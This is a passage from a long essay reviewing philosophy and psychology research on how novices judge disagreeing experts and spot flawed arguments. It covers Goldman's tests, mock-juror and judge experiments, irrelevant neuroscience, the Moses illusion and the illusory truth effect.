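The heart drugs also show how the test could fail even when both sides are honest. In 1985, a cardiologist in favour of the drugs could have cited studies linking irregular beats to sudden death and recordings of the drugs suppressing those beats. A sceptic could have said that nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives, and might have added that drugs of this kind had sometimes made rhythms worse. The advocate was wrong but would have had more evidence and probably more replies, so a novice counting unanswered points could easily have preferred the advocate.

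Grundmann also rejects the simpler idea that laypeople should believe whoever convinces them. They often don't know what to think about a specialised claim, and when they do have a view, it is a poor guide, because many true scientific theories seem absurd to them. He adds that laypeople shouldn't use their own reasons against an expert, since they ought to defer to her. This argument seems less persuasive here, because the layperson doesn't yet know which of the two speakers deserves deference.

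### Evidence about the experts themselves

Goldman lists four kinds of evidence about the experts besides their arguments. The novice can ask how many other experts agree with each of them, what qualifications and assessments they have received from people who can judge expertise, whether they have interests or biases that could distort their views, and how often they have been right before.

Counting experts is less simple than it looks, because some may only be repeating others. Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that expert X believes a certain hypothesis, and that another expert, Y, agrees with her. The two opinions together should multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by

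If X believes a claim and Y agrees with X, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by (chance that X believes the claim if it is true ÷ chance that X believes it if it is false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false).

Suppose an expert, X, believes 80% of the true hypotheses in her field and 20% of the false ones. A novice who starts at even odds should be 80% confident in a hypothesis once he learns that X believes it. If Y is just as reliable and independently reaches the same view, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the novice should be 94% confident. But if Y believes whatever X believes, his agreement adds no evidence, and the novice should stay at 80%. The same is true if Y copies X only 40% of the time, so long as he does so as often when she is wrong as when she is right. By this reasoning, two independent experts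 of X's quality outweigh twenty who all copied a third. Goldman thinks that scientists' habit of criticising one another often gives novices grounds to presume some independence.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, which found that published studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when they had nonprofit sponsors and 5% of the time when they had pharmaceutical sponsors. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot, because the other experts the novice consults will have it too.

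Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence, and that a novice can check one because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric later. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. The participants in the experiment with squiggly lines had a record of this sort. Novices can also check a record of repairs, because a person who can't mend an air conditioner can see that somebody else has mended it. The number of possible repairs is large enough that nobody gets many of them right by luck.

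Laypeople can learn only so much from results. In Levy's example, a mechanic fits new brake pads. If the brakes work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the car needed new ones. Similarly, a doctor could show a patient on a recording that one of the heart drugs had suppressed the irregular beats, but the recording could not show whether the patient would live longer. Grundmann points out that many disciplines, such as history and philosophy, don't make predictions that laypeople could check later. Even the results of past decisions may be in dispute. Levy describes studies that attribute at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the recession of 2008, alongside evidence that overall mortality tends to fall during recessions.

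### Should novices stop trying?

Levy argues that every one of Goldman's tests requires the expertise that the novice lacks. To count independent opinions, the novice has to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other, and they all rely on each other a great deal. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust. Someone who denies climate change can say that the consensus is groupthink, point to sceptics with excellent credentials, and accuse climate scientists of depending on grants. The novice would need to know the field to answer these claims.

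Philosophers criticise experts for "epistemic trespassing", or pronouncing on other people's fields. Levy thinks that a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts is doing much the same and is at least as unreliable. He therefore proposes that philosophers abandon the problem of how a novice could settle such disputes. He thinks people do use Goldman's tests, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust a professor from one of them, while someone who trusts the wrong institutions can check credentials just as carefully and be misled. Levy would rather change the environment so that reliable sources reach more people and are easier to recognise. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers could no longer know their sellers personally.

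His argument works best for the disputes he has in mind, long-running ones in which one side has money and skilled advocates. He accepts that the tests filter out some bad testimony, and that a test that is easy to apply has usually ended the dispute already. His examples are therefore mostly cases where the tests have failed, and we can't learn much from them about how often a conscientious novice gets it right. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, as Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo describe her view, thinks that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can reliably judge whom to believe about climate change. They can find out, for instance, that the deniers evade peer review.

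Grundmann takes a position between them. He thinks laypeople can recognise scientists as experts in a minimal sense, because science selects its members for competence when it works properly. In his view, they should then follow the view most scientists share, unless they learn that the selection has broken down, as it did under Lysenko in the Soviet Union. This is good advice when there is a consensus, but in 1985 it would have led the patient to favour the heart drugs if he had asked what most doctors thought of them.

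### When one person who is right can convince a group

Goldman and his critics agree that novices usually can't judge an expert's argument on its merits. Yet in the group experiments behind "truth wins", argument was usually enough. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis had already explained in 1986 what kind of problem allows this. They called a problem demonstrable to the extent that it meets four conditions:

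1. The members of the group agree on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic.
2. There is enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. The members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

Laughlin and Ellis proposed that the more clearly an answer can be shown to be right, the fewer group members need to have it before the group adopts it; in mathematics, one member is enough.

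In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a puzzle called the Wason selection task. In the standard version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people choose E, or E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Of the 32 students who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six students.

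The groups did better than they would have by only adopting the answer of a member who could solve the puzzle alone. If 9% of people can solve it alone, about 40% of groups this size should contain at least one such person. The estimate is rough, because the 9% comes from only three people out of 32, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some groups worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

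In four experiments published in 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier tested whether groups simply follow whoever sounds most certain. In a typical puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not, and the question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Many people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

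In two of the experiments, people who had answered alone read an argument for a different answer, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone who had been right switched to a wrong one. The least confident participants were no more likely to change their minds than the most confident. In the other two experiments, with adults and with ten-year-olds, participants solved problems alone, then in groups, then alone again. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when she wasn't the most confident. Afterwards, many of the others could solve new problems of the same kind, which is the best evidence that they had understood the argument rather than given in.

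Both sets of puzzles meet all four conditions. Anyone told that Linda must be either married or unmarried can see that this settles the puzzle, because every participant already accepts the warrant.

A correct answer has less of an advantage when a problem only partly meets the conditions. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working separately on problems that required finding a rule from examples. The groups did as well as the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only as well as the second best at finding the correct one. This makes sense because a single example can prove a hypothesis wrong, but several hypotheses may fit all the examples so far, so the member who has the right one can't prove it.

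Most specialist questions are further from the ideal. In 1985, a doctor who suspected that encainide killed people could not have convinced her colleagues the way a student can explain the card puzzle, because the information that would have settled the matter didn't exist. Once the trial had produced it, she could have convinced other doctors quickly. With laypeople, she would have had to explain what a placebo is for and why chance alone was unlikely to produce such a difference in deaths, and they would still have had to take the figures on trust.

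Laughlin and Ellis's third condition describes people who know enough about the field to recognise the right answer but not enough to find it. Levy notes in passing that it may take less expertise to judge between two answers than to work one out from scratch, since the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. The difference between recognising an answer and finding it is very large for the card puzzle, which few students could solve alone although most could see the point once somebody explained it. It was small for the heart drugs, because someone who knew enough to recognise the flaw in the warrant would have known nearly enough to find it.

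## What novices can and cannot tell apart

The heart drug example shows how a novice can miss a flaw, but one example can't show how often novices do. Researchers have measured this by writing a sound and a flawed version of the same argument or scientific study and comparing how people judge the two. They need both versions because a reader who distrusts everything will reject the sound arguments along with the flawed ones.

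### Students and scientists judging the same arguments

Von der Mühlen, Richter and colleagues (2016), in *Judging the plausibility of arguments in scientific texts*, compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 psychologists (eight postdoctoral researchers and twelve doctoral students close to finishing). Everyone read two short texts on theories of smoking and judged each text's 22 statements as plausible or implausible. In five statements per text, the researchers had broken the link between the claim and the reason, each time with a different fallacy: a contradiction, a false dichotomy, an example that didn't fit, a circular reason and an overgeneralisation. The circular statement was that some people react more sensitively to nicotine because they are more susceptible to it. The flawed statements were grammatical, fitted the surrounding text, and were about as long and as easy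 to read as the sound ones.

While reading one of the texts, participants said aloud whatever came to mind, and the researchers sorted the judgments by their basis. Von der Mühlen gives the full results in her dissertation.

| | Students | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed statements recognised | 58% | 76% |
| Sound statements accepted | 81% | 85% |
| Flawed statements matched to the right fallacy | 39% | 60% |
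| Parts of an argument labelled correctly | 42% | 66% |
| Judgments based on whether the reason fits the claim | 12% | 47% |
| Judgments based on intuition | 44% | 27% |
| Judgments based on knowledge or opinion about the claim | 17% | 11% |
| Time per statement | 24 seconds | 34 seconds |

Students and scientists were about equally good at accepting sound statements, and the small difference could easily be chance. The scientists were better at catching flawed statements. The students caught more than half of these, but they also rejected some of the much more numerous sound ones. A typical student would have marked about three flawed and three sound statements as implausible in each text, so only about half of her objections were right.

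In a separate task, participants labeled the parts of short arguments as claim, datum, warrant, backing or rebuttal. Students identified the warrant 25% of the time and the backing 20% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing among the five labels. Participants who did better on this task also tended to be better at judging plausibility.

The recordings show how the two groups differed. One student said of the circular sentence about nicotine, "I don't know why, but that just doesn't sound plausible to me." She was right, but she couldn't have defended her judgment. A scientist objected that "sensitive" and "susceptible" meant basically the same thing, so the reason didn't support the claim. Another student ignored the reason and said that some people are simply more addicted than others. Participants were right 90% of the time when they judged a statement by whether the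 reason fitted the claim, compared with 75% otherwise.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the scientists' advantage came from judging arguments this way. The analysis compares the effect of being a scientist on accuracy before and after accounting for how people judged. The standardised effect fell from 0.37 to 0.28 and remained significant. The indirect effect, through the strategy, was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). The strategy therefore explains very roughly a quarter to a third of the advantage.

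Even that may be generous, because participants chose their own strategies. A person can say that a reason contradicts its claim only after noticing the contradiction, and participants did use this strategy more often on the flawed statements than on the sound ones. Some of the 90% may therefore come from people explaining a flaw they had already seen, which would be weak evidence that looking for inconsistency helps someone who hasn't seen it.

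### Skill with arguments or knowledge of the subject

The instructions in this experiment told participants to judge the arguments by their internal consistency and quality, and to set aside their opinions and what they knew about smoking. The results are therefore not good evidence that domain knowledge helps people judge arguments. The flaws were also structural, and the researchers chose obvious ones that people could detect without formal training in argumentation.

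Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, notes that the task required no prior knowledge and concludes that scientists judged arguments better because they could "forget what they know". On this reading, the students hadn't yet acquired that skill. The interviews partly support him. Several students said the task was hard because they had to ignore their own opinions. Among the participants who found it difficult to match statements to fallacies, 74% of the students said they weren't familiar with all of the fallacies, compared with 33% of the scientists.

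Still, the experiment doesn't rule out subject knowledge as the reason for the scientists' advantage. They were reading about their own discipline, so they may have recognised a circular definition more easily because they knew the vocabulary. Von der Mühlen acknowledges that it is unclear how far their skill extends beyond psychology, and suggests testing them on other material. If they did as well on texts about geology, the skill would be general, but if their advantage disappeared, they must have been using their knowledge of psychology despite the instructions.

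There are also more ordinary explanations. The scientists were on average nine years older, had come through years of selection, and took longer over each statement. They also earned 25 euros an hour, while students got 8 euros or course credit. Jarrett suggests that the scientists may simply have been more motivated to follow the instructions.

In *The ability to evaluate arguments in scientific texts*, Münchow, Richter and colleagues (2019) later tested 225 students, mostly of psychology and teaching, on the same five kinds of fallacy. The test contained 30 arguments in two texts, one about smoking and one about self-awareness. Students did better if they had higher verbal intelligence, were better at labelling the parts of an argument, or believed more strongly that psychological knowledge changes. School grades made no detectable difference.

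Students who did well on the test also had better grades at university, even after allowing for verbal intelligence and school grades. Naming the right fallacy predicted university grades best and explained a further 20% of the variation in them. However, only 77 of the 225 students reported their university grades, so the result may depend on who chose to answer. The test was also rather unreliable, with internal consistencies between 0.54 and 0.64 for its first part, so its scores are more useful for describing groups than for judging individual students.

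Students found flawed arguments harder to judge than sound ones. Those who judged a flawed argument correctly took longer than those who got it wrong, while those who judged a sound argument correctly were faster. This suggests that readers find a flaw by stopping to look for one, but can accept a sound argument without much thought. The average student had an estimated 90% chance of rejecting the most obvious flawed argument, but only about a 25% chance of rejecting the hardest. Arguments that contained more information for their length were easier to judge, especially if they were flawed. That would make sense if the main difficulty is working out a warrant that the writer left unstated.

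Educated readers miss many flaws that can be found from the text alone, and they get better at spotting them as they learn how arguments work. These studies don't settle how well readers spot flaws that require knowing how the field works.

### Flawed studies presented to jurors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The justices expected cross-examination and opposing experts to protect the jury from any bad science a judge admitted by mistake. Psychologists then began to test whether the people in a courtroom could tell good studies from bad ones.

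McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, asked 248 people eligible for jury service to read a summary of a trial. A woman was suing over a hostile work environment, and an expert testified for her about a study of how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour towards women. In the version where the study was sound, the researchers had randomly assigned men to see either sexualised or ordinary advertisements. A woman who didn't know which advertisements each man had seen then interviewed him.

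Each flawed version changed one thing. In one, all of the men saw sexualised advertisements, so there was no control group to compare them with. In another, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have affected how she treated him or what she noticed. In the third, one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest. The interviewer was therefore a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result.

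The participants rated the study and the expert lower when the study had no control group, but they rated the versions with a confound or a biased interviewer about as highly as the sound version. None of the flaws affected their verdicts.

*I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) describes a similar experiment, in which 223 people considered a criminal trial. A man was accused of abusing his stepdaughter, and an expert for the defence described his own research on how suggestive questions affect children's memories. Again, the participants rated the study lower only when it had no control group. The researchers had predicted that people who couldn't detect the subtler flaws would rely on peer review and rate the study higher if a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Instead, when the study had no control group, people were more inclined to think the defendant guilty if the study was published,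 even though it was evidence for his side.

These are average ratings from people who each saw only one version. Each version in the second experiment had about 56 readers, so the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. It may therefore have missed a slight sensitivity to confounds among jurors. Their sensitivity to missing control groups isn't very dependable either. In an earlier experiment, McAuliff and Kovera found it only in people who enjoy thinking hard. In the dissertation *Juror need for cognition and sensitivity to methodological flaws*, McAuliff reports that 252 mock jurors did not respond to a confound, a biased experimenter, or sample size.

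### Judges and lawyers

In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), the same research group asked judges to read about a similar harassment case and a similar expert, and to decide whether they would let her testify. Overall, 17% said they would. The figure was 17% when her study was sound, 11% when it had no control group, 17% when it had a confound, and 24% when it had a biased experimenter. These differences were not significant, and peer review made no difference either.

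Few people have more practice at assessing arguments than judges, but most judges are novices on research design. In a national survey by Gatowski and colleagues, only 5% of state judges showed a clear understanding of what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and 4% of what an error rate is, although the Supreme Court had told them to consider both. In the experiment, judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher and the confounded study lower than the other judges did. This is what one would expect if knowing about research methods helps judges see the flaw. However, the researchers didn't assign the training, so judges who had chosen to study science may have differed in other ways.

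In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera describes giving lawyers the same materials, and they did no better. Whether or not the study was flawed, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony. When they described how they would cross-examine the expert, they rarely mentioned flaws in the design, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. They were vigilant, since their job is to attack the other side's expert, but if they object to every study, they don't help a jury decide which one is bad.

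### Which signs of quality laypeople use

*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) compared laypeople with people who had doctorates, using four samples of about 90 people each. Each person read several short criminal cases, all of which included a summary of false-memory research that pointed to the suspect's innocence. The research had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. Some readers also saw summaries of an ordinary study, a replication (a repeat of an earlier study to see if the result holds up) and a meta-analysis (a combination of the results of many studies). For others, the summary sometimes mentioned that the researchers had preregistered their study, meaning that they had publicly recorded their plans beforehand.

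Laypeople had more confidence in the findings of large studies than in those of small ones (68 against 53 on a scale of 0 to 100 in one sample, and 65 against 54 in the other). People with doctorates distinguished between them more sharply (70 against 43, and 73 against 50). People with doctorates also had more confidence in replications (62) and meta-analyses (64) than in single studies (57), while laypeople rated all three about the same.

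Before seeing any cases, all participants had to read a glossary and answer questions about it correctly, so the laypeople had learned what a replication and a meta-analysis are. But they seem to have lacked the experience that shows why these definitions matter, such as seeing how often a single striking result fails to reappear.

The finding on sample size seems to contradict McAuliff's dissertation, where jurors ignored sample size. But Wiechert and colleagues showed each person both large and small studies, whose sample sizes differed by a factor of a hundred. A small sample is easier to notice next to a large one. Jurors in a real trial usually hear about one study and have to know for themselves whether its sample is small.

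Preregistration made no difference to either group. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the researchers note that a plan offers little protection if it is vague or the scientists ignore it. More surprisingly, none of these features affected how guilty people thought the suspect was, even among those with doctorates. The average guilt ratings were close to the middle of the scale, and people with more confidence in the research were no more likely to think the suspect innocent. People who notice that one piece of evidence is better than another don't always use this in their final decision. These were brief fictional cases, though, and a juror who had spent a week hearing evidence might treat it differently.

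### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

Technical details may make it harder for novices to see a flaw they would otherwise notice. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They described well-established findings in psychology, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Each finding came with a good or a bad explanation. For the curse of knowledge, the good one was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

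Half of the explanations also included a phrase about brain scans and the brain area involved. The phrase added nothing to the logic, because knowing where something happens in the brain doesn't explain why people make that particular error. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3.

When the explanations contained no neuroscience, 81 people with no special training gave the good ones an average rating of 0.86 and the bad ones −0.73, so they could tell a real explanation from a circular one. With irrelevant neuroscience added, the good explanations averaged 0.90 and the bad ones 0.16. The addition barely changed the ratings of good explanations, but it cut the gap between good and bad by more than half.

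Weisberg and colleagues also tested 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course, at the beginning and end of the semester. Both times, they too found explanations more satisfying when irrelevant neuroscience was included. The 48 experts, who had advanced training in cognitive neuroscience or related fields, did not. They rated good explanations lower when the neuroscience was there, presumably because they could see that it was irrelevant.

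Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues replicated the basic effect in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), which reports four experiments with 385 college students. Irrelevant neuroscience improved the ratings, and pictures of brain scans had no further effect. Students who were better at analytical thinking were no less susceptible. But the neuroscience now raised the ratings of good and bad explanations alike, which makes it less certain that neuroscience specifically hides circularity. It may just make any explanation sound better, in which case a careful reader comparing two explanations that both mention the brain could still prefer the right one.

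It is also unclear how unusual neuroscience is in this respect. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant information from other sciences was less appealing than irrelevant neuroscience. But *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) found that people preferred explanations in several sciences when they included irrelevant facts from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. Either way, readers have to know what an explanation in a field needs before they can recognise that part of it is irrelevant.

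### What people go by when they can't judge the content

People who can't judge an argument can fall back on judging its source, as another mock trial showed. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed people a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether chemicals called PCBs could have caused a man's illness. They varied the complexity of one expert's testimony and the strength of his credentials. When he spoke plainly, jurors relied mainly on what he said, and his credentials hardly mattered. When his testimony was highly complex, stronger credentials made him more persuasive.

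It is reasonable for a person who can't follow an expert's testimony to rely on the expert's credentials, since in everyday life people with better credentials are probably right more often. But then an expert with a distinguished career and a weak case does better if he makes the case complicated, because a jury that understood it might see that it was weak.

*The Gatekeeper Effect* reports that people were less critical of expert evidence, and more persuaded by it, when they met it in a trial than when they read the same evidence elsewhere. Telling them that a judge had reviewed the evidence made no further difference, which suggests that they had already assumed it. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* draws the same conclusion. But the study of judges suggests that they may not be able to check the science, so jurors may be trusting evidence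 that nobody has checked.

Hearing an opposing expert mostly made jurors doubt both experts instead of giving them the knowledge they lacked, according to an Association for Psychological Science article. They did better when the second expert used a visual demonstration to show them the flaws in the study and explain why these undermined the first expert's conclusions. Cross-examination by a lawyer who understood the science helped jurors notice a missing control group, but it didn't help them with a study that poorly measured what it claimed to measure, or with an unreliable psychological test.

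People also use the source when they could have judged the argument themselves. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 Americans a short introduction to logical fallacies and had them rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half contained a fallacy. One commenter argued that fear of snakes had kept many Nepalese people alive over the years, so people should stick to the tradition. Everyone rated comments from the same collection, but the researchers told one group that a human had written them, another that an AI had, a third that a human had with an AI's help, and a fourth that an AI had with a human's help. A fifth group saw no label. Humans had actually written all of the comments with help from AI.

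Sound comments got about the same ratings whatever the label, 3.84 on average. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when labelled as written by an AI, and 2.59 when labelled as written by an AI with human help. But they averaged 3.35 when labelled as written by a human and 3.37 when labelled as written by a human with AI help. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.4 points without a label and 0.5 points with either human label. People who saw either human label also finished about three minutes sooner.

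People were no stricter with comments labelled as AI-written than with unlabelled ones. They seem to check strangers' arguments by default and relax when told that the author is human. The labels hardly affected how three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the comments.

Nahar and colleagues chose fallacies so they could study reasoning without the influence of domain knowledge. This works better for some of their eight fallacies than others. A slippery-slope argument claims that one step will lead to a series of worse ones, and it is a bad argument only if the later steps are unlikely. Someone who doesn't know the subject has to guess how likely they are, and she has to make a similar guess about a hasty generalisation. She may reasonably give the benefit of the doubt to an author she trusts.

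### Everyday arguments

However, there is a good deal of evidence that ordinary people can judge ordinary arguments. The most extensive comes from the Netherlands, where van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels spent about ten years asking people who had never studied argumentation how reasonable they found short dialogues. *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (2009) collects the results. In one dialogue, a man praises the way a Ford drives, and the other person tells him he doesn't know the first thing about cars.

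Direct personal attacks scored an average of 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 7, while replies that broke no rule of good discussion scored 5.29. The participants weren't told which replies were fallacious and had no list of fallacies to consult. They did not always agree with the theorists. For example, they gave 4.45 to replies that accused the other person of not practising what he preached, which the theorists also counted as a fallacy.

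In a later study, the same researchers disguised the personal attack as criticism of someone who was claiming an expertise he didn't have. People found the disguised attack much less unreasonable. This makes sense, because it is fair to question the authority of someone who has none, and a reader can't tell whether the criticism is fair without knowing something about him.

Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens, in *Arguing about Desirable Consequences* (2012), studied how convincing people found common kinds of argument, such as appeals to authority and analogies. Philosophers have criteria for judging such arguments. An appeal to authority, for instance, is better if the authority is an expert on the matter. Readers' ratings followed many of these criteria, but not all. This fits what Mercier and Sperber expect of people evaluating others' arguments.

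Jurors can sometimes tell strong evidence from weak. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, mock jurors read about a child who had accused someone of abuse and then taken it back. Some read testimony about Child Sexual Abuse Accommodation Syndrome, an account that experts have often used in court to explain why abused children behave this way, but which has no sound scientific basis. Others read testimony that drew on research, and they rated that evidence as more credible and more rigorous. It also led to more guilty verdicts than no expert testimony did. This result contrasts with the experiments on confounds, where every expert referred to a study and only a detail of its design differed. Here, the two kinds of testimony may have differed in ways that a layperson could see, such as whether the expert referred to studies.

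### Where the boundary seems to lie

The faults people caught and missed don't divide neatly into faults of logic and faults of fact. People missed a confound even though they could read in the summary, in plain English, that a different woman had interviewed each group of men, and they knew that people respond differently to different interviewers. They apparently lacked, or didn't think to apply, the rule that a comparison shows the effect of one thing only if nothing else differs between the groups.

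Whether novices can judge an argument seems to depend mainly on its warrant, the rule that links the evidence to the conclusion. They do well when the warrant is a rule they use in ordinary life, such as that insulting someone doesn't refute him, or that a car mechanic's opinion on vaccines isn't worth much. People sometimes ask "Compared with what?" in daily life, and jurors noticed missing control groups in some experiments but not others. Most people learn to control for a second difference between two groups only in a course on research methods, and few jurors or judges seem to have applied this rule. Only people with doctorates recognised that a meta-analysis is better than a single study.

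On this account, some domain knowledge is knowledge of rules rather than facts, and the rules can apply well beyond one subject. A psychologist who understands confounds could also find one in a study of fertiliser. That would explain why von der Mühlen's scientists did well without using what they knew about smoking. With the heart drugs, though, a critic needed the facts as well.

Whether novices recognise a flaw also depends on how it is presented, even for one person and one kind of flaw. Weisberg's novices could recognise circular explanations, but did so less well when the writer mentioned the brain. Nahar's participants could recognise fallacies, but did so less well when they thought a human had written them. In both experiments, people had the knowledge they needed to judge the argument but used less of it when these cues were present. A test that presents a flaw in plain language,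 with no hint of its source, therefore probably overestimates how often novices will spot it in a technical answer from a source they trust.

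## Why the check can fail even when knowledge is present

Weisberg's novices and Nahar's participants failed to use some of what they knew, and experts do the same, even in their own fields. Using their knowledge doesn't help people if what they believe is wrong, or if they mistakenly think their knowledge covers the question.

### Knowing a fact and not using it

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", though most of them know that it was Noah who took the animals in the Bible. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this mistake, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might have no answer, but participants still answered about 52% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the relevant facts.

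*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes a common explanation: people compare a question with their memory only roughly and answer it if enough matches. Moses is an easy substitute for Noah because both are male leaders in the Old Testament. When Erickson and Mattson put Nixon in the question instead, the illusion disappeared. This kind of comparison usually serves people well, since speakers often get a word wrong and listeners understand them anyway.

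Participants might also have noticed the mistake and politely ignored it, or not cared. To test the first possibility, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 people 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and always included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Participants still fell for the illusion 54% of the time. They were then asked for the facts directly, for example which biblical figure took the animals. Excluding questions about facts that participants didn't know lowered the figure only to 52%. In another experiment, some students won 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 for each wrong one. They fell for 8.1 of 20 distorted questions on average, compared with 9.6 among students with nothing at stake.

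People may miss errors in a question because they know the relevant facts only slightly, but experts also miss some in their own field. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested graduate students in biology and history. Both groups answered questions on both subjects while watching for errors, such as the word "oil" in "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. Since each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other, a difference in general ability can't explain this. But the students still missed some errors in their own field, even when the researchers printed the wrong words in bold and underlined them.

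Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who overlook an error in one question may use it to answer a later one, even if they knew the right answer beforehand. This could distort the results of Speckmann and Unkelbach's knowledge test, which came after the distorted questions. Someone who knew the story of Noah but had just read about Moses and the ark might answer "Moses" when asked who took the animals, and the researchers would conclude that she had never known.

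Making people more careful doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Song and Schwarz's *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), people who read questions in a hard-to-read font noticed more of the distorted ones but gave fewer correct answers to an ordinary question. Experts can be too suspicious as well. In *Don’t overthink it*, experts looking for mistakes in simple diagrams of business processes reported more mistakes that weren't there than novices did. The lawyers who criticised sound and flawed studies equally often were also too suspicious.

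People who fall for the Moses illusion may still sense that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) gave 100 Americans five seconds to answer each question while they remembered a pattern of crosses. The participants then rated their confidence and answered again with no time limit. They recognised 20% of the distorted questions at first and 36% when they had time to think. Their confidence averaged 72% for initial wrong answers to distorted questions, compared with 90% for correct answers to ordinary questions.

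Participants who went on to correct their answers had doubted them most. Those who kept a wrong answer had been only slightly less confident than usual, and this difference was no longer significant when the researchers excluded "don't know" responses. Doubt is therefore useful, but it was weaker for wrong answers to the questions that fooled the most participants.

### Repeating a claim

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. They usually explain it by fluency, meaning that a repeated statement is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Researchers had long assumed that the effect occurred only when people didn't know whether the statement was true.

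In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) tested whether knowledge stops repetition from making false statements seem truer. Students first rated how interesting a set of statements was, and later judged whether those statements and some new ones were true. Some were false in ways that most students could recognise, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. The researchers also tested what each student knew. Repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted something the student knew. This doesn't mean that students came to believe the false statements, but it does mean that their knowledge didn't fully determine their judgments.

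Fazio and colleagues proposed that people often go by fluency first and consult their knowledge only if fluency doesn't decide the answer. The alternative is that they consult their knowledge first. To see how much the order matters, suppose someone can recall the relevant fact 90% of the time and guesses "true" half the time when she has nothing to go on. Suppose also that repetition raises the chance that fluency leads her to answer "true" from 20% to 40%. If fluency comes first, she will accept a falsehood about a familiar subject 24% of the time when it is new and 43% of the time when she has seen it before. If knowledge comes first, the figures are 6% and 7%.

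*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) supports the second account. The researchers revised both models, which then performed about equally well on seven existing datasets, including those of Fazio and colleagues. The researchers next ran an experiment with 198 people that included very implausible falsehoods. Repetition affected these least (standardised effect 0.17, against 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements), and only the model that put knowledge first fitted the results.

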